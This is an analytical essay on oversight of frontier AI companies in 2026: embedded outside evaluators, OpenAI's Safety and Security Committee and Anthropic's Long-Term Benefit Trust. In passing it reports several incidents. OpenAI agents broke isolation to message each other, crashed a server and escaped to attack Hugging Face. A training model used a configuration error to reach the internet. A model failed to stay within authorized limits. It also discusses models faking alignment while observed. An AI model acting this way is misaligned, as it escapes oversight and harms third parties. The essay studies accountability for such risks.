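Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested the finished model just before release, which would not have caught the problem either. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the behavior arose much earlier in development. Apollo is an evaluator and would benefit from more access, but its argument is sound. A company uses a new model internally for some time before selling it, and the model can do damage during that period.

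### Evaluators inside Anthropic

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised that outside evaluators embedded in the company would have ongoing access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman soon promised the same for OpenAI.

Anthropic has largely kept the promise with METR. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or company practices. It can redact passages in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may publicly object that a redaction went too far as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants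 s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the six employees' work.

These terms are better than what the companies first wanted. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. METR evidently had some bargaining power, perhaps because Anthropic had made its promise so publicly and METR was one of the few organizations that could help Anthropic keep it.

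Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing what Anthropic wrote about chemical and biological weapons in its August risk report, and needs the company's approval to publish.

Anthropic and Accenture, a large consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

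Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among its requirements for evaluators, including that they hold no equity in the company they evaluate and don't depend on it financially. It's hard to see how Accenture's work fits the spirit of that rule. Accenture is big enough to survive the loss of one client, but that doesn't guarantee its independence, since Andersen was also big enough when it audited Enron.

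### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI named its assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, set out its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Starting in early December, its staff will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's tests catch deception and manipulation by its models. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies equipment and workspace. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and decides on every request for more access. It can ask for cuts to the report, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

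The limit on internal models is serious, since the Hugging Face attack happened during development. But OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will get the full report, and Transluce can complain to it directly. So at least some of the committee's information will come from people who don't work for OpenAI's managers.

According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them. OpenAI approves in advance which employees they may interview. If anyone else approaches the Apollo team, it has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo also can't publish what an employee told it unless OpenAI formally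 confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but Apollo is allowed to tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged that the work would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed.

Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is a point in Goodfire's favor, but the possibility of a later sale gives it an unusual reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

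None of this gives assessors the access an employee has, as Transluce acknowledges about its own pilot. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, noted that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise, but he welcomes the pilots and considers the assessors well chosen.

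Employees also need to feel safe talking to assessors. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe it dismissed them over how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, which reposts a CNBC story. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but employees who believe Balesni will be careful around an assessor whatever the contract allows.

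### The White House accord and the state bills

On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI and other large AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised to maintain internal controls, have a board committee oversee them, and work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary, and each company picks its own auditor. A company that dropped its auditor would risk embarrassment but no legal penalty. The promise had some effect, since ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presents its four assessors partly as a way of keeping it. Whether the board committee helps will depend on who chooses its members and what they can block.

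The table compares these arrangements with the older ones. Its entry for METR's funding is an inference from METR's own fundraising and from a Tom's Guide report that Anthropic plans for nonprofits to use their own funds.

| Outside check | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | Who can end it | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | The plant | The plant and the regulator |
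| Gujarat, reformed | A random draw | A central pool | Not the plant | The plant and the regulator |
| INPO | INPO | The utilities together | No single utility, in practice | The utility, up to its board |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Probably METR's donors | Anthropic | The public, with some cuts |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic; limited rights to publish so far |
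| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves the staff | Transluce, apart from computing and workspace | OpenAI, by not extending the pilot | The SSC in full, the public in part |
| White House accord | Each company | Left open | Each company | Left open |

A law could take some of these choices away from the company. State legislators have considered outside checks in Illinois's SB 315 and in California's SB 813 and AB 1405. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have had California's attorney general approve private organizations to certify AI developers, and certification would have helped a developer defend itself in some lawsuits over harm. A developer that can choose among several certifiers has an incentive to look for the most lenient one, so the plan would have depended on the attorney general's willingness to withdraw approval from lax certifiers.

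AB 1405, also in its 2025 version, would have required AI auditors to enroll with the state and let people report their misconduct. Enrollment helps identify impostors, but Gujarat's auditors filed false reports even though they had certificates they could lose. The clause to look for in SB 315 or any other audit law is the one on who hires the auditor. A legal duty to be audited stops a company from ending audits altogether, but the company can still replace a strict auditor with a friendlier one unless the law prevents that.

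### Depending on the company for access

Critics doubt that a market like this can produce strict auditors. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that "the problem, as always, is money". Evaluators need paying customers, and the obvious ones are the AI companies, of which there are very few. An audit team in Gujarat could have up to fifteen clients, so losing one might cost it about 7 percent of its business, whereas an evaluator that works for two AI companies could lose half its business if one of them left.

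METR avoids much of this by raising money elsewhere. In its August 2026 funding update, it reported commitments of around $71 million over six months. But it still needs access, which only the companies can give, so a company can pressure an evaluator it has never funded. If Anthropic and OpenAI both shut an evaluator out, it could pay its staff for years but would have little to examine.

Gyges (2026) answers "No" to the question in his title, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. He wrote in September, before METR and Anthropic announced their terms. Those terms let METR publish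 without a veto, which addresses part of his complaint, but Anthropic could still end the arrangement.

Friendships are a weaker objection than they seem, because evaluators, like oversight bodies, can't exclude every expert with ties to the companies. But METR could keep people with close friends or partners at Anthropic off the team. OpenAI's rules for its assessors cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which can at least address the prospect of a later job at the company.

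Donors can bias an evaluator in the other direction. An evaluator funded mainly by people who fear AI may raise money more easily after an alarming report than after a dull one. The remedy is the same as for leniency. In Gujarat, the engineering colleges would have caught an auditor who exaggerated pollution as readily as one who hid it, and a second AI evaluator could likewise repeat a sample of the first one's tests.

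Defenders of the present system reply that nobody else has the skills or the access. Anthropic wants evaluators who can tell when a test is misleading, for instance because a model pretends to share its developer's aims only while it is being observed. It also argues that a few trusted outsiders have to read its evidence on the public's behalf, because publishing some of it would help criminals or competitors. The company compares these outsiders to the examiners whom financial regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect.

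The point about skills is a good one, because an ordinary accounting firm couldn't do METR's work, and a government that hired evaluators tomorrow would have to recruit many of them from METR, Apollo and the companies themselves. But the company decides who gets access, so it can't reasonably cite an outsider's lack of access as a reason for choosing its own examiners. Bank examiners work for the government, so a bank can't refuse them access.

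A version of the Gujarat reform might be possible for AI, with companies paying into a common fund according to their size and someone they don't control assigning the evaluators for a fixed term. Choosing evaluators at random would make little difference with only four or five qualified groups, but the fixed term would still protect an evaluator who found something bad. Rechecking a test for deception would also be harder than remeasuring smoke, because two competent teams may disagree about whether a model's behavior was deceptive. Even an accurate report might change nothing without a regulator that could act on it.

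Copying INPO would be harder. AI companies compete for the same customers, so they would hesitate to let a rival's engineers inspect them, and one company's accident might bring the others business. They don't insure one another as reactor owners do. If a law made every large AI company pay part of the cost of a disaster at any of them, each would have a strong reason to want its rivals strictly inspected. Without such a law, their main shared interest is in avoiding the regulation that might follow a disaster, and a company that is behind its rivals may be willing to take that risk.

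Apollo's four months at OpenAI run into 2027, so it will take a while to see how the embedded evaluators behave once they find something their host dislikes. Transluce has promised to publish what access it requested, which requests OpenAI declined, and how this affected its conclusions. That list is worth reading before the findings, because an evaluator that asked for a lot and recorded several refusals has probably done more than one that asked for little and got all of it.

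## Judging OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has some of the strongest written powers of any oversight body at an AI company. Outsiders know of only two occasions when it formally used them, both from its chair Zico Kolter's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit. Two state attorneys general secured most of the powers in writing, so their documents are a better guide to the committee than OpenAI's own descriptions.

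### How the committee became independent

OpenAI created the committee in May 2024, as it began training a new model. Four directors led it: Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, the chief executive. Five OpenAI employees joined them, according to SD Times' *OpenAI forms new Safety and Security Committee*. Six of the nine members, including Altman, therefore worked for the company they were supposed to check. Their first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safeguards. When Kolter joined in August, OpenAI (2024) still described the committee's job as making recommendations.

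The review led to a better committee. In September 2024 Altman, Taylor and the employees left the committee, TIME reported. Kolter became chair, and the other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired Army general. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the committee would oversee model launches "along with the full board" and could delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. Altman still sat on the full board, so it was unclear whether the committee could stop a release that he and the other directors wanted.

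That December, OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California objected. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit, and OpenAI's mission is to benefit "all of humanity". OpenAI changed its plan, and in October 2025 both officials agreed not to oppose a version in which the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. The committee therefore owes much of its present position to officials who could have gone to court.

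### What the committee may decide

Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) set out these conditions:

- The committee belongs to the Foundation's board. It can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
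- A contract between the Foundation and the company gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission. They may not consider stockholders' financial interests.
- The committee's chair can't be a director of the company, but may attend every meeting of its board and board committees, and receives the information its directors regularly get.

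The rule about the mission is much stricter than ordinary law for public benefit corporations, which lets directors balance the public benefit against profit. An OpenAI director who voted to release a dangerous model because the company needed the revenue would be breaking the company's charter. Proving it would be hard, since few directors would write that reason down. Not For Private Gain, a group of former OpenAI staff and public advocates, campaigned against the restructuring. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) asked the attorneys general to require a written record of the committee's reasoning at the time of each important decision.

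The scope of the approval right is less clear. The memorandum refers to a September 2024 resolution for the committee's authority, but OpenAI hasn't published the resolution, the contract, or its interpretation of "safety and security". The committee's remit covers both developing and deploying models, but the only drastic step either attorney general names is halting a release. If the committee can't also stop a training run or an internal test, it has no power over the stage at which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

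OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, adds to the doubt. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them, and the committee "provides oversight of these decisions". This wording suggests that management's decision stands unless the committee objects, whereas an approval right would normally mean that nothing goes ahead until the committee agrees. A busy part-time committee would stop far fewer things if it had to object than if its approval were required, and only the unpublished contract could show which system OpenAI uses.

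OpenAI has announced no change to the committee's legal powers during 2026. It would have to notify California's attorney general before making a material change, but wouldn't have to tell the public.

The rules that the committee oversees changed in May 2026, when OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. Not For Private Gain (2026) calls it a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework because it omits commitments such as the promise to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of capability. OpenAI says the older framework remains the foundation of its approach. Both could be right, but California can penalize the company only for violating the newer, weaker framework. The committee is therefore the main body able to hold OpenAI to the commitments that appear only in the older one.

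### Who sits on it

The table combines the board members listed in OpenAI's *Our structure* with the three new directors the Foundation announced in 2026. It is out of date if anyone has left the board or the committee since.

| Foundation director | Also on the company's board? | On the SSC? | On the board before Altman's return in November 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Yes | No | Yes |
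| Adam D'Angelo | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paul Nakasone, Nicole Seligman | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bret Taylor, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Adebayo Ogunlesi | Yes | No | No |
| David Vélez, Robin Vince | Yes | No | No |
| Zico Kolter, Paul Christiano | No | Yes | No |

Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. Before the new appointments, seven of eight did. Three of the committee's five members sit on both boards, so the two who serve only the Foundation can't win a vote unless a company director joins them.

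Nine of OpenAI's eleven directors (82 percent) are co-opted, meaning they joined after the chief executive took office, if we count from Altman's return. Counting from when he first got the job could only raise that share. The average was 47 percent in the American companies that Coles and colleagues studied. D'Angelo is the only independent director who was on the board before Altman's return, so independent directors who aren't co-opted make up 9 percent of the board, compared with about a third in their sample. Four of the committee's five members are co-opted.

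These are poor scores, but Altman didn't choose his board freely in 2023, and D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss him, now sits on the committee. The appointments of Vélez and Vince, neither of whom joined the committee, raise more doubt about the board's independence, because both run companies that OpenAI features as customers on its website, according to Not For Private Gain. OpenAI Foundation introduced them as leaders in financial services.

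Kolter is well qualified. He heads Carnegie Mellon's machine learning department, and in 2023 his team found automated ways to get around the safeguards of large language models. When he joined the board, he was also chief technical adviser to Gray Swan, an AI safety and security startup, and chief expert at the engineering company Bosch. A safety startup could easily want OpenAI or its rivals as clients, so it would be useful to know whether he still advises Gray Swan and when he recuses himself.

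Christiano joined in September 2026. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He gave two main reasons for thinking the danger had become acute. The first was that AI systems may soon be able to do all of AI research, which could make AI advance faster than people can make it safe. The second was that companies train their agents to get as much reward as they can, which could teach the agents to undermine human control and hide what they have done. Christiano put the risk of catastrophic loss of control at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over three years. He warned that these were personal estimates and didn't come from a precise model.

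A reader may find those numbers far too high, or wonder how someone who believes them could approve any release. His partial answer to the second point is that an acceptable level of risk would take coordination between companies and countries, but one developer can still help by improving its safeguards, sharing evidence and slowing down when necessary. He hasn't said publicly which test result would make him vote against a model.

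He also remains a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates AI models. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he will recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations in that role. The recusal applies only to his government work, so he can still take part in the committee's decisions about OpenAI. It addresses the most obvious conflict of interest, but the government loses his help with evaluating every company's models. He also worked at OpenAI for four years, which raises the question of whether he still has a financial interest in it.

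Committee members also have a less personal financial interest, through the Foundation. It owned 26 percent of the company after the restructuring, a stake worth about $130 billion, and will receive more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the committee toward speed. Members wouldn't receive the money themselves, but they might reasonably think about the medical research it could fund. Because the Foundation is itself a stockholder, the rule about the mission should keep the share price out of their safety decisions, though it can't stop them from thinking about what the money could do.

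### What the members are told

In 2024 OpenAI said company leadership would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and members would have regular contact with the safety and security teams. Kolter, the committee's chair, has another source of information because he has the right to attend the company's board meetings. This arrangement is much better than Boeing's before the 737 MAX crashes, but Kolter can learn from the company's board only what managers have told it.

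The months before the Hugging Face attack show why that matters. Not For Private Gain assembled a timeline from what OpenAI and its researchers disclosed afterwards. OpenAI's agents began exchanging messages on an improvised board on 12 May, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. On 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test but advised that stopping the test "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests on 7 July, and the agents soon got out again and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI realized that its own models were responsible only about a week later, after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

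Nobody has said publicly when the committee first heard about any of this. Either members didn't know about the message board or the crash, in which case the reporting system failed on the risk the committee exists to oversee, or they knew and let the tests continue. The first explanation seems more likely, since even the employees who noticed the message board didn't understand what it meant at the time.

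The committee also appears to have no staff of its own. The Foundation has hired people for grants and general operations, but Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of anyone employed to help it oversee the company. Five part-time members can't read the records of thousands of agents, or even know which to request.

If the committee lacks analysts, OpenAI's management isn't necessarily to blame. The California Attorney General's memorandum requires the company to supply, free of charge, the staff and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. So if analysts are missing, either the committee hasn't asked for them or the Foundation's board hasn't insisted. The outside assessors who started work at OpenAI in November may help a little, because Transluce will give the committee its full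 report.

### Who can remove or overrule it

Ordinary stockholders would have trouble removing the committee. They can remove directors of the company with a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If votes follow share ownership and the Foundation still has its 26 percent, the other stockholders would need about nine in ten of their own votes to reach two-thirds without it. The removed directors could still keep their seats at the Foundation. Kolter and Christiano aren't on the company's board, so stockholders can't vote them out.

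The Foundation's board is the greater threat. It presumably decides who sits on its committees, and nine of its eleven members are also directors of the company. If the committee blocked an important product, these nine would have to judge the dispute according to the mission, just after hearing about the lost revenue in their company role. The memorandum requires them to take annual training on keeping the two duties separate, which the company's own chief compliance officer helps provide.

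The attorneys general gave OpenAI a year to have at least one director, besides the committee's chair, who served only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI met Delaware's version of this condition by appointing Christiano about seven weeks before the deadline. California's version calls for "at least one current NFP director", meaning a director of the nonprofit. On a strict reading, a director already in office in October 2025 should have given up their company seat. That would have changed the balance more than adding a new director did, especially since OpenAI added two more directors to both boards that same year.

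Both officials can still go to court if the Foundation's directors neglect the mission. The California official can also meet senior company managers every quarter and members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee twice a year. Oddly, the memorandum doesn't require such meetings with the Safety and Security Committee, whose members would have the most to report.

### The record of 2026

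In the Musk trial, Kolter testified that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", according to Not For Private Gain. He said the committee had also caused delays on many other occasions by asking for more information before its final review, and that there had been no pushback. He didn't give the dates, models or reasons in the quoted testimony, and he had some interest in describing his own committee favorably. Still, he described specific acts that could be checked against OpenAI's records.

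The table compares those requests with the main safety decisions of the summer and autumn.

| Decision | When | Who made it, according to public accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Formally request two delays | Before or during the 2026 trial | The committee |
| Continue, then resume, the agents' cybersecurity tests | 27 June and 7 July | OpenAI's staff |
| Oversee the investigation of the Hugging Face attack | After the attack | The committee, by OpenAI's account |
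| Pause some training and hold back the largest run | August | Management |
| Restart the largest run | 28 August | The company; no person or body named |
| Release GPT-6 Astra | From 3 September | The company; no person or body named |
| Stop training and testing the most capable models | After 20 September | The company; no person or body named |
| Shelve GPT-6.1 Astra | Reported 28 September | The company; no person or body named |

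The August pause was expensive. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on models intended for release for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It also began monitoring far more of its agents' activity, which raised the computing cost of that work by about a fifth. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, the safety, security and research teams are expected to pause the activity. This sensible rule gives employees the power to stop it.

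Executives explained the August measures to the public. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, a vice president, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist. In September, Greg Brockman, the president, said that "we" had slowed several runs and reworked many processes, according to Exame's *Precisamos levar os riscos a sério* (2026). None of these accounts mentions the committee. Its members may have been involved privately, but the public evidence suggests that management was responsible for the measures.

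GPT-6 Astra was probably the committee's hardest case. OpenAI decided on 7 August that the model might have critical cybersecurity capabilities, later confirmed that rating, and began releasing the model on 3 September, the news agency AFP reported. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for a critical model even during development, but it didn't specify them because OpenAI had planned to update the framework before any model reached that level. OpenAI hadn't updated it when it gave Astra the rating, so its staff worked out the rules while applying them.

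The committee bears some responsibility for that gap. In 2024 OpenAI promised a safety framework for launches that the committee would approve, and the existing one dated from April 2025, although the company had said it would review it at least once a year. Members could have refused to let Astra go ahead until the new rules were ready. But they may have approved the release after careful study, with good safeguards in place. OpenAI hasn't published the committee's decision or its reasons, so outsiders can't tell how carefully it reviewed the release.

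OpenAI handled the September incident better than the one in July, when it took about a week to discover what its agents had done. In September, a model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI's monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person started to review the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The company then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, as the Chinese technology site ITHome reported in November.

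Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorized limits in internal tests. The committee has the power to halt a release, so OpenAI could easily have credited it with this decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, instead describes holding back the model as the company's own choice and presents the committee as a body that may oversee such decisions.

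OpenAI itself also issued the guidelines for safer training on 29 September. They cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

### Why management's caution proves little about the committee

OpenAI's managers deserve some credit for making several decisions in these months that slowed the company down and cost it money. But the committee exists to stop managers when they want to go ahead and shouldn't, and management's own decisions to stop don't test whether it can do that.

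The August pause is weak evidence that the committee does useful work, because managers would probably have paused training with a diligent committee above them, an idle one, or none at all. OpenAI's agents had just attacked another company, which had reported the attack to law enforcement, and the press was watching. The two delays Kolter described are much better evidence, because a useless committee would have been unlikely to ask for them.

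The same reasoning limits what critics can conclude. Managers may have held back GPT-6.1 Astra because they expected the committee to object, in which case the committee was effective without voting. Its members may also have objected in private. The company could easily clear up much of this uncertainty.

A disagreement inside OpenAI may eventually provide a better test of the committee. In November, The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety* described Brockman's push into the cybersecurity business and a coming clash over safety. Selling cybersecurity products would give the company a commercial reason to release the capabilities that made Astra dangerous. If executives disagree about such a product, the committee will have to support one side or stay out. If it overrules the more powerful side, outsiders will finally have a clear case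 of the committee changing a decision that management wanted.

### The case for the committee, and against it

Defenders can point to powers that most oversight bodies lack. The committee can halt a release that OpenAI's own rules permit, its members must put the mission ahead of profit, and two attorneys general can sue if the Foundation's directors fail in their duties. The chair and the newest member understand the technology well, and the newest member has said publicly that the company isn't doing enough. Kolter testified that the committee formally asked for two delays, and it apparently got them, so it has had some effect. That weakens the complaint by a critic named Weissman, who told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

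Critics can reply that a request nobody resisted may have been for a small delay that managers didn't mind. They can add that the committee has no known staff, that company directors hold three of its five seats and nine of the eleven seats on the board above it, and that the rulebook was out of date when the most dangerous model arrived. Their best evidence is the Hugging Face attack. Warning signs accumulated inside OpenAI for two months, and there is no indication that the committee knew of them or intervened.

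The committee seems to work as a check on releases that managers are already unsure about. We don't know whether it could stop a release they badly wanted, and the overlap between the boards is a good reason to doubt it. There is little evidence that its members are opportunists, and none that they are pursuing a cause outside its mandate. The committee's weaknesses are more likely to be a lack of information and staff, which replacing its members would not fix.

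The restructuring agreement requires the company to report publicly on its mission at least once a year. A useful report would disclose which two models the committee asked to delay and for how long, how many people work for the committee, on what date members first heard about the agents' message board, and how they voted on Astra. OpenAI could publish all of that without helping a competitor or a hacker.

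## Judging Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model, while Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) can only choose directors, who then oversee the managers. That is still a lot of power, because a few trustees who own no stake in Anthropic can elect most of its board. The company was valued at $2.01 trillion when its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026).

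Anthropic's seven founders have the only comparable power, so much depends on what would happen if they and the trustees seriously disagreed.

### How the Trust works

The Trust holds Class T stock, a special class with almost no financial value that lets the trustees elect and remove certain directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, explained the design in 2023. They had helped draft it as Anthropic's outside lawyers, so they knew the rules well but were not neutral about them.

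At first the trustees could elect one of five directors, later two, and finally three. According to the charter passage in a comment on AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, the last stage was to begin in May 2027 or eight months after the board found that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Anthropic raised the money quickly, and *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* estimates that the trustees gained the right to elect a majority in November 2024.

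The board now has seven seats. The Trust appoints four directors and the founders effectively control the other three, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). After reading the filing, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called one of the Trust's seats "trickier" than the rest. That fits Head Topics' report that one of the Trust's choices also needs a committee's consent. If so, the trustees and the founders could each count on three directors in a dispute, and the seventh would be someone both sides had accepted.

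Trustees usually manage property for particular people, but Anthropic's trustees serve the company's own purpose. They must make sure that Anthropic balances profit with the interests of the people it affects and with its mission of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Safety is a large part of that mandate but not all of it.

If the trustees think Anthropic is about to release a model it hasn't tested enough, they can ask for the test results and try to persuade the directors. If that fails, they can remove the directors they elected and choose others, who can order a delay or dismiss the chief executive. TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying in 2023 that the Trust "could not remove the CEO or President", which is correct only about the trustees themselves. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke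 with Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, told TheWrap that a crisis like OpenAI's could happen at Anthropic too.

Replacing directors is a slow way for the trustees to influence a release, and the model could be out before the new directors meet. Anthropic wanted the trustees to make sure, for instance, that the company's leaders had reasons to evaluate models carefully instead of racing to be first. They could do that by choosing directors well, years before any emergency. Anthropic never expected them to intervene in daily decisions.

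### The trustees from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors, but they must first consult the company's directors and chief executive. Terms last one year. Morley and colleagues present this as a way for trustees to reevaluate one another often, but it also means a trustee who annoys the others can lose the seat quickly.

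| Trustee | Background | Time on the Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah, the chair | Global health | Since 2023 |
| Jason Matheny | Head of the research organization RAND | 2023 to December 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | AI alignment research | 2023 to April 2024 |
| Kanika Bahl | Head of the charity Evidence Action | From 2023; gone by August 2026 |
| Zach Robinson | Head of Effective Ventures US, a charity in the effective altruism movement | From 2023; gone by August 2026 |
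| Richard Fontaine | National security | Serving in August 2026 |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Law and international affairs | January to August 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Former chair of the US Federal Reserve | Serving in August 2026 |

In 2023 a critic could have worried that the Trust had too many people from one movement. TheWrap pointed out that Christiano and Robinson both had ties to effective altruism, as did some of the OpenAI directors who had just dismissed Sam Altman. By 2026 Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, had nearly the opposite worry. He thought the remaining trustees might represent concerns about foreign policy and economic disruption well, but concerns about losing control of AI less well. However, he noted that Bernanke had endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about that danger.

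The lack of specialists matters less here than it would on OpenAI's committee. Trustees have to judge directors rather than tests of models, and someone who has run a central bank may do that better than an alignment researcher. But trustees still have to recognize which candidates would understand whether a test is sound and which would accept whatever managers told them, and having at least one trustee with technical knowledge would help. Christiano could have filled that role, but he now sits on OpenAI's committee.

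### Cuéllar's move to Anthropic

When Cuéllar joined the Trust on 21 January 2026, Anthropic (2026) cited his experience in law, governance and international affairs. He had been a justice of California's Supreme Court and was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Weinberg and Pau (2026) reported in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* that he left the Trust in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. The experience Anthropic cited suits the executive job just as well, so there is an ordinary explanation for the move.

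The possibility of a later job at Anthropic bears on the Trust's independence. Trustees earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and receive no shares, according to an unnamed source cited by Weinberg and Pau. Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion in equity (NPR), or about $44 million each on average. Early employees presumably hold most of it, and a new executive would get a different amount. But the gap is so wide that the prospect of a job could influence a trustee more than the fee does. Keeping trustees from owning shares does little to reduce that influence if they can join the company as soon as they leave the Trust.

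Cuéllar's departure also left three trustees in a body meant to have five. If they decide by majority, two people can now choose most of the directors of one of the world's most valuable companies, and the founders would need to persuade only two trustees to avoid a quarrel with the Trust. One trustee's illness or change of job also matters a great deal in a body this small.

### What the trustees are told

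The trustees may request any information reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. They may also use the company's resources, which could let them make up for their lack of technical knowledge. Anthropic can refuse for certain reasons, such as protecting customers' confidential information or avoiding a clearly unreasonable expense. It must also notify the trustees before some major steps. The 2024 charter, for example, required five days' notice before anyone sold or transferred stock with half or more of the votes.

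According to Weinberg and Pau's source, trustees often attend board meetings and advise on safety and policy. At these meetings they hear what the directors hear, but at Enron and Boeing that information was not enough for directors to oversee the company effectively.

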